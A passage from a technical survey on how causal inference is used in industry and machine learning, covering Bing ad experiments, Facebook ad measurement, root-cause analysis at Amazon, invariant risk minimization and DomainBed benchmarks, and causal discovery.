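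clicks per page. If Bing had instead tried the high reserve on only 10 pages, each would have a weight of 60, and a single extra click would move the estimate by 0.06. Bottou and colleagues therefore discarded pages whose weights exceeded a cap and calculated how much bias this could cause. Their intervals distinguish uncertainty from having too few pages, which more of the same data would cure, from uncertainty about reserves that the system had hardly tried.

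In the real experiment, Bing multiplied its mainline reserves by a random number, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7, on 22 million result pages over five weeks. Bottou and colleagues used these logs to predict what would happen at other reserves. As a check, they lowered the reserves by about 18% on a separate slice of traffic during the same weeks, and the measured advertisements, clicks and revenue closely matched the predictions. The randomization slightly raised the number of mainline advertisements but didn't significantly change clicks or revenue.

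Bottou and colleagues considered the do-calculus but preferred "much simpler causal inference techniques" that gave usable confidence intervals. They wrote that the do-calculus completely solves the problem of identification, but that its formulas often combine estimated probabilities in ways that amplify errors.

The causal graph was still useful because it shows that scores influence clicks only through the advertisements displayed, since users never see the scores. The weight can therefore compare the probabilities of the displayed advertisements under the two rules instead of the probabilities of the scores. For instance, if a query has no eligible advertisements, both reserves produce the same empty page, which now gets a weight of 1 instead of 0.5 or 3. The graph also shows that this substitution fails for revenue. Scores affect revenue through prices as well, so Bottou and colleagues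 had to add the prices of the clicked advertisements.

With the same logs, the change in method markedly reduced the uncertainty due to limited experimentation and extended the range of reserves for which the estimates were usable. This comparison is effectively an ablation on a production system, but it does not show that Bing's advertising team kept using the method. The estimates also assume that users and advertisers do not react to a change in reserves, whereas real advertisers adjust their bids over the following weeks.

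### Learning from logged decisions

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of calculation off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how one decision rule would perform from records of another. They used it before the Bing study, and survey statisticians had weighted observations by the inverse of their sampling probabilities since the 1950s. Bottou and colleagues acknowledge that others had proposed such methods "without causal interpretation" for many of the same problems, citing a 1998 reinforcement learning textbook and work by Lihong Li and colleagues in 2010 and 2011 on testing recommendation rules with logged data.

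In one of Bing's refinements, Bottou and colleagues reduced noise by predicting clicks with a model and using the weights only to correct the model's errors. They note that this method is identical to the "doubly robust" technique that Miroslav Dudík and colleagues published for the same kind of decision problem in 2012, and that biostatisticians had already used the idea extensively. They argue for keeping the graph because the standard formulation, with a context, an action and a reward, hides the intermediate steps that made the improved weights possible.

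Unbiased learning to rank applies the same weighting to search results. A search engine can learn from clicks, but users click on the top results partly because they look there first. In 2017 Thorsten Joachims and colleagues proposed dividing each click by the probability that the user looked at that position. If users look at the fifth result a fifth as often as the first, a click on it counts five times as much. The engine can estimate these probabilities by occasionally swapping results at random. The method has a link to the Bing study, because Joachims had worked on learning from logs with Adith Swaminathan and their 2015 work cites it. But the method shares only the weighting with that study, and the weighting does not require a graph.

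### Facebook's randomized benchmarks

Bing's estimates worked because Bing had made the random choices itself and knew their probabilities. Advertisers running ordinary campaigns have no record of random choices or their probabilities. They know who saw the advertisement and who bought something, and they or their consultants try to adjust for differences between people who saw it and people who didn't.

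Researchers can check these adjustments against Facebook's advertising experiments. Facebook randomly assigns targeted users to a test group or to a control group that never sees the campaign. When the campaign's advertisement would have won an auction to reach a control user, Facebook shows the runner-up instead. The difference in purchase rates between the two groups gives the campaign's effect. Since some users in the test group never see the advertisement, researchers divide this difference by the share who do. If 1.077% of the test group and 1.000% of the control group buy, and 77% of the test group saw the advertisement, the effect on those who saw it is 0.077/0.77 = 0.1 percentage points. This calculation uses random assignment as an instrumental variable, following Imbens and Angrist (1994).

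Researchers can imitate an advertiser that has no experiment by discarding the control group from a real one and comparing exposed with unexposed users in the test group. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) did this with several matching and regression methods for 15 American Facebook campaigns from 2015, covering 500 million user observations. In half of the campaigns, every method misjudged the increase in purchases by a factor of three. The methods usually overestimated it, because Facebook shows advertisements to people it expects to respond.

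*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) is a later, larger study with newer methods. It used 663 experiments from 2019 and 2020 and more than 5,000 facts about each user to compare double machine learning, which Uber and Microsoft also use, with an older method that groups users by propensity score. Both methods used predictions from deep learning models. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which a campaign raised the rate of an outcome among people who saw it.

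| Outcome | Randomized experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity-score method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Estimates for individual campaigns were less accurate than these medians suggest, because overestimates and underestimates partly offset one another. For final steps, the typical gap between the double machine learning estimate and the experimental one was 57 percentage points, against a median true lift of 5%. The two estimates differed significantly in about three quarters of all comparisons. Adjustment still helped, as double machine learning came closer to the experiment than a raw comparison did in roughly four out of five cases. Both methods were more accurate for campaigns aimed at new customers than for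 those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser.

Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Whether a user sees an advertisement depends on details of each auction, which platforms typically do not store because of the cost. In a causal graph, those details would be an unmeasured common cause of exposure and purchase, and the do-calculus would show that the effect cannot be computed from the observed data. That would have been a useful warning, but Gordon and colleagues reached the same diagnosis from potential outcomes by asking whether ignorability was plausible. They conclude that measuring advertising accurately will continue to require randomized experiments.

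### Finding root causes at Amazon

Causal graphs are better suited to root-cause analysis, because engineers can get most of the graph from their own systems. A large website may run on dozens of microservices, small programs that call one another. When the site slows down, many of them look abnormal at once, and an engineer has to find which one caused the slowdown. Tracing software records which service calls which, and this can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each caller to the service it calls. Delays spread the other way, from the called service to its caller, so reversing the arrows gives a rough causal graph.

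The theory also defines the root cause in an SCM as a variable whose own equation has changed, so that its direct causes no longer explain its value. A service that is slow only because its database is slow is not the root cause, because the way it depends on the database has not changed.

Amazon researchers built the PetShop benchmark to compare methods on this problem by injecting 68 faults, such as memory leaks and overloaded databases, into a demonstration pet-adoption website with 41 components (Hardt, Orchard and colleagues, 2023, *The PetShop Dataset*). Each method had to identify the faulty service. The table pools their results over three traffic patterns and two kinds of symptom, slow responses and failed requests.

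| Method | Given the graph? | How it works | Correct service among its top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traversal | Yes | Follows abnormal services back to one with no abnormal cause | 59 of 68 |
| CIRCA | Yes | Fits linear equations to normal data and looks for services that break them | 54 of 68 |
| Correlation | No | Ranks abnormal services by their correlation with the symptom | 53 of 68 |
| Counterfactual attribution | Yes | Fits an SCM and estimates how much each service's changed behaviour contributed | 33 of 68 |
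| RCD | No | Learns the relevant part of the graph from data | 25 of 68 |
| ε-Diagnosis | No | Looks for services whose measurements have changed | 6 of 68 |

The causal definition did best in its simplest form, traversal, which needs only a graph and a way to detect abnormal readings. Counterfactual attribution, which Amazon researchers introduced in 2022, uses much more of the theory and did much worse. Hardt and colleagues suspect that the rate of failed requests varied too little in normal operation for the software to learn the equations. When each method had to return a single cause, plain correlation beat all the others, including those that had the graph.

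PetShop probably makes correlation-based methods look better than they are. The site that customers see is at the end of every causal chain and shares no common cause with another service, so two of the usual reasons that correlations mislead are absent. The traffic is also artificial. Every method, causal or not, reported root causes even when nothing was wrong, which would be a nuisance in practice. *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions* (2025) later introduced a method that did best on PetShop's harder slowdowns, in which the faulty service deviates least from normal.

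*Graphical Causal Reasoning for Root Cause Analysis in Cloud Networks* (Chraim, Janzing and Evans, 2026) describes a related tool deployed at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which engineers used in more than 800 incidents over seven months. To learn its graph from about 25,000 past incidents, the tool first drew an arrow from one type of event to another if the first type's history helped predict the second beyond what the second's own history could, a test that the economist Clive Granger introduced in 1969. It then used conditional independence tests on groups of three variables to separate direct from indirect causes. To diagnose a new incident, it multiplies the probabilities along each chain of arrows leading to the customer's problem and picks the most likely starting point.

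On 35 incidents that experts had diagnosed, the tool's first choice was right 26 times, compared with 17 for rules written by engineers. These incidents had already got past the existing automated rules, which may have put the rule-based method at a disadvantage. Blaming the last event before the problem, a very crude guess, was right 21 times, only five fewer than the tool on a small sample.

The learned graph does not qualify as a causal graph in Pearl's sense. It contains cycles, and some of its arrows point the wrong way, such as one from link faults to hardware errors. Chraim and colleagues attribute this to delayed alarms. They also call their assumptions "certainly oversimplifications" and say that the analysis would not scale without them. The tool does run formal independence tests, and it meets the standard for use. However, its comparisons are with other methods, so they do not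 isolate what the independence tests add to Granger tests.

An AWS team with some of the same members has since moved further from explicit causal models. *NetCause* (Chraim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on 1,500 incidents to predict how faults spread through a network with a known layout. To judge a suspected fault, the program deletes it from the record and measures how much the model's predictions change. The method "does not aim to recover a global SCM", because that would require strong assumptions about a very complex system. Deleting a fault still simulates an intervention, but the result represents the real effect only if no hidden cause influences both earlier and later faults. On 31 past incidents, NetCause's top suspect was a true cause 11 times, compared with 6 for a rule-based score. With five guesses each, NetCause did no better than ranking faults by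 their distance from the problem.

### Company practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent accounts of measurement inside companies mostly describe tools from econometrics. At LinkedIn, a randomized test of software that recommends sales leads was impractical, according to *Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI* (2025). The company instead used difference-in-differences to compare sales representatives who had the recommendations with others, over the six months before the launch and the six months after. If, for example, the group with recommendations goes from 10 deals a month to 16 while the other goes from 10 to 12, the estimated effect of the software is four extra deals a month.

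Difference-in-differences assumes that without the software both groups would have changed by the same amount. Unlike back-door adjustment, it can therefore handle unmeasured differences between the groups, as long as their effect stays constant. An ordinary causal graph does not express this assumption, because its arrows do not show the size of effects. Alibaba has combined the method with propensity-score matching to measure changes to its search system, and *Unbiased Platform-Level Causal Estimation for Search Systems* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a deployment in a large marketplace.

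SCMs appear in surveys of the field. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) credits Meta and Alibaba with production systems that reduce bias in recommendations through randomized tests and "direct structural causal modeling". It also lists uplift modelling at Netflix and Amazon. This is weak evidence, because a phrase in a literature review doesn't show whether any of these systems runs a step that depends on a graph.

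The graphical theory may have a better chance of being used to combine several kinds of evidence. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg et al., 2026) draws on a roundtable of academics and practitioners, and its co-authors include staff of Netflix, Spotify, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. One of its three themes is how to choose and combine experimental, observational and synthetic evidence. Pearl's formulas for carrying results from one population to another address part of that problem.

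In June 2026 Netflix released oci-agent, an open-source program in which an AI agent carries out much of an observational analysis under human supervision. Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, report that it has run more than 100 analyses a month at Netflix since then. The first version estimated the average effect of a single yes-or-no treatment with a doubly robust method. The agent checks whether the treated and untreated groups are comparable, removes cases with extreme propensity scores and tests how sensitive the result is to hidden confounding. The human analyst still frames the question and scrutinizes the causal assumptions.

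## Invariance and prediction in new environments

Pearl claimed in 2018 that coping with changed conditions requires a causal model. Researchers can test this claim by comparing predictions with outcomes in a new environment. Domain generalization means training on data from some environments to predict well in an unseen one. Work on it goes back to at least 2011 and had produced several shared data sets by 2018.

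*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a network that learns to tell cows from camels. In its training photographs, most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network can classify these photographs well by relying on the background, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Researchers call the link between cows and grass a spurious correlation.

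### The argument from stable mechanisms

The causal approach starts from two premises:

- A change of environment alters the equations of some variables in an SCM but leaves the equation of the target, Y, alone.
- A predictor that uses only Y's direct causes depends on no equation except Y's.

The relationship such a predictor has learned therefore holds in every environment. The usual conclusion that it should also predict best in a new environment needs a further assumption, because a stable relationship can be weak.

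A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows the difference. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = N₁

Y = X₁ + N₂

X₂ = Y + N₃

The N's are independent noise terms with mean zero. N₁ and N₂ have variance s, which differs between environments, and N₃ has variance 1. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 in every environment. Regressing Y on both features gives

Ŷ = X₁ · 1/(s + 1) + X₂ · s/(s + 1)

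Both features are noisy measurements of Y. X₁ differs from Y by N₂, which has variance s, and X₂ differs from Y by N₃, which has variance 1. The best combination weights each feature in inverse proportion to its noise variance, so the weights change with s.

Suppose an analyst fits both models where s = 10. The two-feature model then has weights of 1/11 and 10/11. The table gives the mean squared error of each model in four environments.

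| Environment | X₁ alone | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| s = 10, as in training | 10 | 0.91 |
| s = 20 | 20 | 0.99 |
| s = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| s = 10, but someone sets X₂ to 1,000,000 | 10 | about 826 billion |

As long as the equation for X₂ stays the same, the two-feature model predicts better than the causal model whenever s is above 0.83, even though its weights are correct only at s = 10. The causal model predicts better when s falls far below its training value or when something interferes with X₂.

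The formal guarantee concerns the worst case. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, consider a set of features S such that Y has the same distribution given those features in every environment. Let β_S be the weights from regressing Y on S, with zeros for all other features. They prove that

β_S minimizes, over all β, the largest value of E_P[(Y − βᵀX)²]

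where P ranges over every environment in which Y keeps that distribution given S. This is a minimax guarantee, since it makes the maximum error as small as possible. It has three conditions:

- Y has the same distribution given S in all the training environments, which an analyst can test.
- The same holds in the new environment, which nobody can test in advance.
- Y is a linear function of the features in S plus noise that has the same distribution everywhere. A more general version of the theorem drops the linearity.

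The direct causes of Y qualify as S if the data include all of them and no environment changes Y's equation. The chain above violates the noise condition because the variance of N₂ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues allow such changes within a finite range.

Engineers usually care more about likely environments than about the worst one imaginable. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also analyzed average performance, in a model where Y affects another feature with a strength that varies at random between environments. If that strength averages zero, leaving the feature out gives a lower average error than pooling all the data and using every feature. If the average is not zero, leaving the feature out does so only when the strength varies enough.

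### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, ran the argument in reverse. If a model based on direct causes predicts equally well in all environments, then an analyst can look for the causes by looking for stable predictions. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), works as follows:

1. Take every possible subset of the features.
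2. For each subset, regress Y on it and test whether the errors have the same distribution in all environments.
3. Keep the subsets that pass. With high probability, the true set of direct causes is among them.
4. Report as causes the features that appear in every subset kept.

ICP clearly applies a formal step of the causal theory, and it gives valid confidence intervals. But it was a tool for finding causes, and it suits small tables better than images, because twenty features have more than a million subsets to test and no single pixel causes a photograph to show a cow. ICP also tends to be cautious, rejecting most features as causes.

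### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted the same stability from a neural network. Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), learns a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Writing Rᵉ for the average error in environment e, IRM minimizes

Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)

subject to the constraint that, for every training environment e,

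w ∈ arg min Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄

The constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible in every environment. Suppose 80% of cows stand on grass in photographs from one country and 90% in photographs from another. If Φ keeps the background, the best classifier weights it differently in each country. This breaks the constraint, so Φ has to drop the background.

Solving this exactly is very hard, because each constraint contains an optimization problem of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraints with a penalty and minimizes

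Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here Φ makes the whole prediction and w is a dummy multiplier. If scaling all predictions up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the gradient there is not zero and the penalty is positive. In the chain example, the causal model's penalty is zero in every environment. The penalty for the two-feature model fitted at s = 10 is also zero at s = 10, but about 2.7 at s = 20.

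In invariant risk minimization (IRM), λ sets the weight given to invariance. At λ = 0, only the ordinary error remains, and IRM becomes empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard practice of pooling all the data and minimizing the average error. Any fair comparison of IRM with ERM therefore measures the effect of adding the causal step.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) takes no causal graph as input, and Arjovsky and colleagues called assuming one "awkward" for pixels. They took from causal theory a definition of environments as interventions on a structural causal model, and the result that a predictor is invariant under all permitted interventions only if it uses the direct causes of Y and nothing else. On a generous reading, IRM's penalty implements that result.

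"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests its method, IRM, on Colored MNIST, a dataset made from standard handwritten digits. The label is 0 for digits up to 4 and 1 for the rest, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in training, but is usually wrong in the test. Standard training by empirical risk minimization (ERM) reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, whereas IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network that saw only grey digits reached 73.0% in the test.

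In the doctoral thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, from December 2019, Arjovsky (2019) acknowledges how far invariant risk minimization (IRM) was from practice. Arjovsky reviews robotics, vision and language, but notes that the chapter is not about applying IRM to them, adding, "I wish it were."

### DomainBed

A year after the IRM paper, two of its four authors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, published *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which introduced a much harder test called DomainBed, a set of seven image collections with shared code. One collection, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and a method trains on three styles and predicts on the fourth. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods, giving each the same network, data and number of tuning attempts, and trained 45,900 networks in all.

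No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point. The results for IRM depended on how the researchers chose settings such as λ:

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, average of 7 collections | IRM, average of 7 collections | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back examples from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
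| Examples from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM has a large advantage on Colored MNIST only if the researcher tunes it on the test environment, which is impossible when the environment is new. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider such tuning valid for benchmarking. On the five collections of natural images, IRM's penalty produced no consistent improvement under any of the three tuning procedures.

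ERM also beat the best published results on the four collections where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. They suspected this was due to a larger network, careful tuning and stronger data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of each image. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) says DomainBed showed that most earlier gains came from inconsistent evaluation.

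IRM was thus included in a widely used benchmark but showed no difference on its realistic parts. Colored MNIST, which was meant to promote IRM, has been more successful than the method, and researchers still use it to test new methods. Its design follows the structural equations of the chain from digit to label to colour, so causal theory shaped this benchmark, though it is a synthetic one.

### Why IRM fell short

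Soon after DomainBed, theorists found a more fundamental problem than tuning. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a model with two kinds of hidden feature: invariant features, which relate to the label in the same way in every environment, and environmental features, such as an image's background, whose relation to the label can change. They assumed unlimited data from each training environment, so a shortage of examples cannot explain their results.

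If the input is a linear mixture of the features, invariant risk minimization (IRM) finds the best invariant predictor when the training environments outnumber the environmental features. When they don't, IRM relies on environmental features, and a classifier that uses only those features can achieve a lower training error than the invariant one. For example, if backgrounds vary in a hundred independent ways, IRM needs more than a hundred training environments, but the PACS image benchmark provides only three.

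The result for non-linear mixtures is worse for IRM. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that behaves almost identically to the invariant one on the training data, so it incurs almost no penalty, but behaves like ERM in any environment sufficiently different from the training environments. If the spurious correlation reverses there, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. IRM therefore works only where the training environments roughly cover the possible environments, and ERM works there too. The proofs extend to several successors of IRM, including risk extrapolation (REx), which penalizes differences in error between environments.

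Other work attributes IRM's failures to the simplifications in IRMv1. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple setting in which IRM selects an invariant predictor that generalizes worse. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) explains that IRMv1 allows predictors that the original constraint would rule out, and selects them when their training error is lower. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) calls the way IRM enforces invariance a "fundamental design flaw". Both 2022 papers propose repairs.

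### Larger and more varied data

The IRM paper explains why ERM might be enough. It ends with a dialogue between two students, one of whom points out that people label most image collections by looking at the images. The pixels then cause the label through the annotator's judgement, which is much the same everywhere. A network that learned this judgement perfectly would make no errors in any environment, and ERM could find such a network given data from enough environments. This argument does not apply to labels that come from elsewhere, such as a biopsy result paired with an X-ray.

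Later practice relied largely on training data from more environments. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, without an invariance penalty. It matched a standard network on ordinary photographs and did far better on drawings of the same objects. Alex Fang and colleagues found in 2022 that the variety of the training images accounted for most of this gain.

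Pretrained networks also make it harder to test how a model performs in an unseen environment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that the usual definition of the task does not address them. The millions of web images used to train such a network probably include sketches, so a test on sketches no longer shows how it performs in an unseen environment.

Scaling up models has not stopped them from relying on spurious correlations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large models on questions about images where a misleading cue points to the wrong answer, and the best model scored 37.9%. The models date from mid-2025 and the benchmark concentrates on hard cases, so the score is weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

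### Causal features in sixteen tables

Images are a poor test of the basic argument because nobody can list the direct causes among a million pixels, so tables with named columns are better. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, including one on predicting diabetes. Each task had data from different environments. They consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort the features by their relation to the target.

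| Label | Criterion | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The feature almost certainly affects the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue | Education, sex, past smoking |
| Arguably causal | All causal features, plus those where influence may run both ways or an effect is plausible but uncertain | Obesity, diet, exercise |
| Anti-causal | The target almost certainly affects the feature, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue | High blood pressure, heart disease |

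Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models on the causal features, the arguably causal features, or all the features together. In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new environment, up to the margin of error. The models with the arguably causal features came next, and those with only the causal features came last.

Some of this was to be expected, since the causal sets were small. In two hospital tasks they contained 5 features out of 7,491, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome. The causal models also did not make up for their lower accuracy with a smaller drop between environments, except in one hospital task where the model simply predicted the most common outcome. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly larger for causal features than for all features.

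Five tasks had anti-causal features. On their own, these features predicted about as well as a constant guess in the old environment and sometimes extremely badly in the new one. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks. The stability argument implies the opposite, but the result fits the chain example, where X₂ helps as long as nobody interferes with it.

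Methods that look for invariance automatically did no better. In the eight tasks with enough environments, IRM, REx and three related methods never improved on an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features. ICP identified any causes in only one of six tasks. Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in classifying features as causal could explain the main result, by removing or adding one feature at a time and by trying 500 random subsets per task. The only exceptions came from predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. Accuracy on that task improved when the skill being tested was left out of the features, although it is almost certainly a cause.

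Their explanation is that if the environments contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best possible classifier for one is also the best for the others. An ordinary model trained on plenty of data comes close to that classifier, and discarding features only moves the model further from it.

### Were the features really causal?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the tests violate the theory's assumptions. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps, they found that many features labelled causal had the least stable relationship with the target. In predicting income, for instance, the effects of race and place of birth differed greatly between environments. Many non-causal features hardly shifted. They argue that either the labels are wrong or unmeasured confounders distort the relationships.

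This defends the theorem well, and Nastl and Hardt had already said that they were challenging its assumptions, not its proof. It defends the method less well, because if researchers who study the literature and consult an expert cannot pick out stable causes, an engineer with less time is unlikely to. This difficulty would not surprise social scientists. Nastl and Hardt cite evidence that smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but much less so in California.

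Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation in which the relation between Y and the non-causal features reverses in the new environment. The causal model predicts better than the full model with this reversal and worse without it. However, in their printed equation, the "non-causal" features help determine Y, so the reversal changes Y's own equation. The simulation therefore shows the value of dropping features whose relation to Y will reverse, whatever their causal role.

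Both sides agree that the size of the shift matters. In their own simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features predict better only after a strong shift. They also name real tasks where this might happen, such as predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital. In hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would be dangerous for patients at home.

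Another possible explanation is that most features in tables are causes of the target, so ordinary models use stable relationships anyway. *When Shift Happens* (2025) tested this by simulating 50 features and varying how many were causes of the target and how many were effects. Ordinary models held up well across the range, so the proportion of causes does not explain their success. *When Shift Happens* attributes failures in new environments to hidden confounding.

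### Where causal constraints helped

The clearest positive result comes from choosing features with Pearl's back-door criterion. In *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, Pichler and Hartig (2023) simulated patients whose smoking and diet affect both lung cancer and lung volume. They trained models on observational data and tested them on a simulated trial in which lung volume no longer varied with smoking. Models that included lung volume, a collider, did better on data like the training set, but those that left it out did better on the trial. Choosing features this way made the difference, but Pichler and Hartig had written the causal graph themselves and knew it was correct.

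Most evidence from real data concerns softer uses of causal ideas. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) covers 400,000 patients in nine intensive-care databases. Anchor regression gives extra weight to errors that correlate with a known source of variation, such as the hospital. It keeps all the features and aims to protect against shifts of limited size instead of arbitrary ones. It improved predictions notably, most of all for the hospitals least like those in training. Many other methods had added little to simple baselines in this setting. With enough local data, though, a model trained only on the new hospital's patients did best.

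*CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph to guide a program that constructs new features from existing ones. On American census data, the source of several of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, its models kept 91% to 95% of their performance when they moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. Features from a rival program guided by correlations did worse than the raw features in two of the three moves. In chemistry, *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) reports that its method did best under shifted conditions in 6 of 10 cases but lost some accuracy on familiar data.

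These comparisons test whole systems, so they do not isolate the effect of the causal component, as setting λ = 0 does for IRM. The methods' own developers also ran them and chose the baselines and data. The results may still be correct, but DomainBed showed that such gains can disappear when someone else runs the comparison.

Methods that use Pearl's formulas for transferring results between populations have not yet moved beyond toy data. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) starts with a selection diagram, a causal graph that marks the variables whose equations may differ between environments, and derives the classifier with the best worst-case performance. Its method uses far more of the theory than IRM does, but its image test is on the toy dataset Colored MNIST.

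### Work in 2026

Recent papers use invariance in moderation. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) varied the strength of an invariance penalty on PACS. Accuracy in the new style peaked at a moderate setting and collapsed at high ones, because the network had discarded useful information along with the style.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers a reason why IRM does so well on Colored MNIST. The dataset's spurious signal is simple and shifts a great deal, whereas DomainBed's natural images involve many subtle changes. Even on a version of Colored MNIST, IRM's advantage over ERM shrinks with more data. IRM scored 72% to ERM's 69% with 500 training examples, and 91% to 90% with 2,000.

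Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, question whether invariance is the right target, since a camera artefact can appear in every domain and still be irrelevant. They split a network's representation into segments and score each one with an adaptation of Pearl's counterfactual measure, the probability of necessity and sufficiency. A segment is necessary if replacing it with the same segment from another image makes a correct answer wrong, and sufficient if the answer stays correct when all the other segments change. They report consistent gains in accuracy. However, these swaps show what the classifier relies on, which need not be what determines the label in the world.

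The most direct response to the benchmark results is *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* by Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), including Elias Bareinboim, a former student of Pearl's. They accept that plain ERM frequently beats causal methods on realistic benchmarks and give two reasons. The available environments usually do not reveal which features are invariant, and even when they do, those features may predict poorly in the target environment.

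Their remedy is to collect a few labelled examples from the new environment. Suppose a hospital wants to predict skin cancer in patients whose range of skin tones differs from that in its old data. The causal graph implies that genes and sun exposure are safe features, and one symptom may also be safe. To decide whether to include the symptom, the hospital can train two models on its large old data set, one with the symptom and one without, then use the labelled examples from the new patients to choose between them.

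Kostin and colleagues prove for linear models that if the better model's error is lower by Δ, choosing it reliably takes on the order of 1/Δ new patients, provided that the old data set is large and the features have not shifted too far. Ordinary cross-validation may need on the order of 1/Δ². For a difference of 0.05, ignoring constants, that is 20 patients instead of 400. They also prove that no algorithm can choose reliably with substantially fewer than 1/Δ patients, so in some cases correct causal knowledge does not help. Large shifts tend to make Δ large, so a few new patients can be enough when conditions have changed the most.

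## Learning causal graphs and variables from data

Most of the methods described so far need an analyst to supply a causal graph, or at least to say which features are causes. The dispute over Nastl and Hardt's labels showed how uncertain an analyst's causal knowledge can be. Causal discovery, the last of Pearl's seven tools, is the attempt to learn the graph from data instead.

### Equivalence classes

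Observational data alone usually cannot single out one graph. Suppose Y is directly linked to both X and Z, but X and Z are not directly linked to each other. The arrows can then point in four ways.

| Graph | X and Z | X and Z, given Y |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Associated | Independent |
| X ← Y ← Z | Associated | Independent |
| X ← Y → Z | Associated | Independent |
| X → Y ← Z | Independent | Associated |

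The collider in the last row leaves a distinctive trace. The other three graphs imply the same independence, and Bayes' rule shows that they can also generate exactly the same distributions:

P(x) P(y | x) P(z | y) = P(z) P(y | z) P(x | y) = P(y) P(x | y) P(z | y)

These three graphs cannot be distinguished from observational data, even an unlimited amount, because they imply the same independences. Such a set of graphs is called a Markov equivalence class. An experiment that sets Y can distinguish them, because it changes only Z in the first graph, only X in the second, and both in the third.

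The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, finds the equivalence class with independence tests. It first links every pair of variables, then removes a link if the pair is independent given some of the others. Next it orients the colliders and any other links whose direction follows from them, and leaves the rest undirected. PC assumes that the data include all common causes. It also assumes faithfulness, which means that no independence in the data comes from effects that cancel out, but nobody can fully test whether faithfulness holds.

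Stronger assumptions about the equations can identify a single graph without an experiment. Shohei Shimizu and colleagues proved in 2006 that linear equations are enough if the noise is not Gaussian (bell-shaped) and there are no hidden common causes. For example, let Y = X + N, where X and N are independent coin tosses worth +1 or −1. Predicting Y from X leaves the error N, which is independent of X. The best prediction of X from Y is Y/2, and its error depends on Y. The error is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, but 1 or −1 when Y is 0. Only the true direction leaves an error independent of the predictor, whereas both directions would if X and N were Gaussian. Other proofs rely on non-linear equations with additive noise, or on noise variances that are equal or known.

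### NOTEARS

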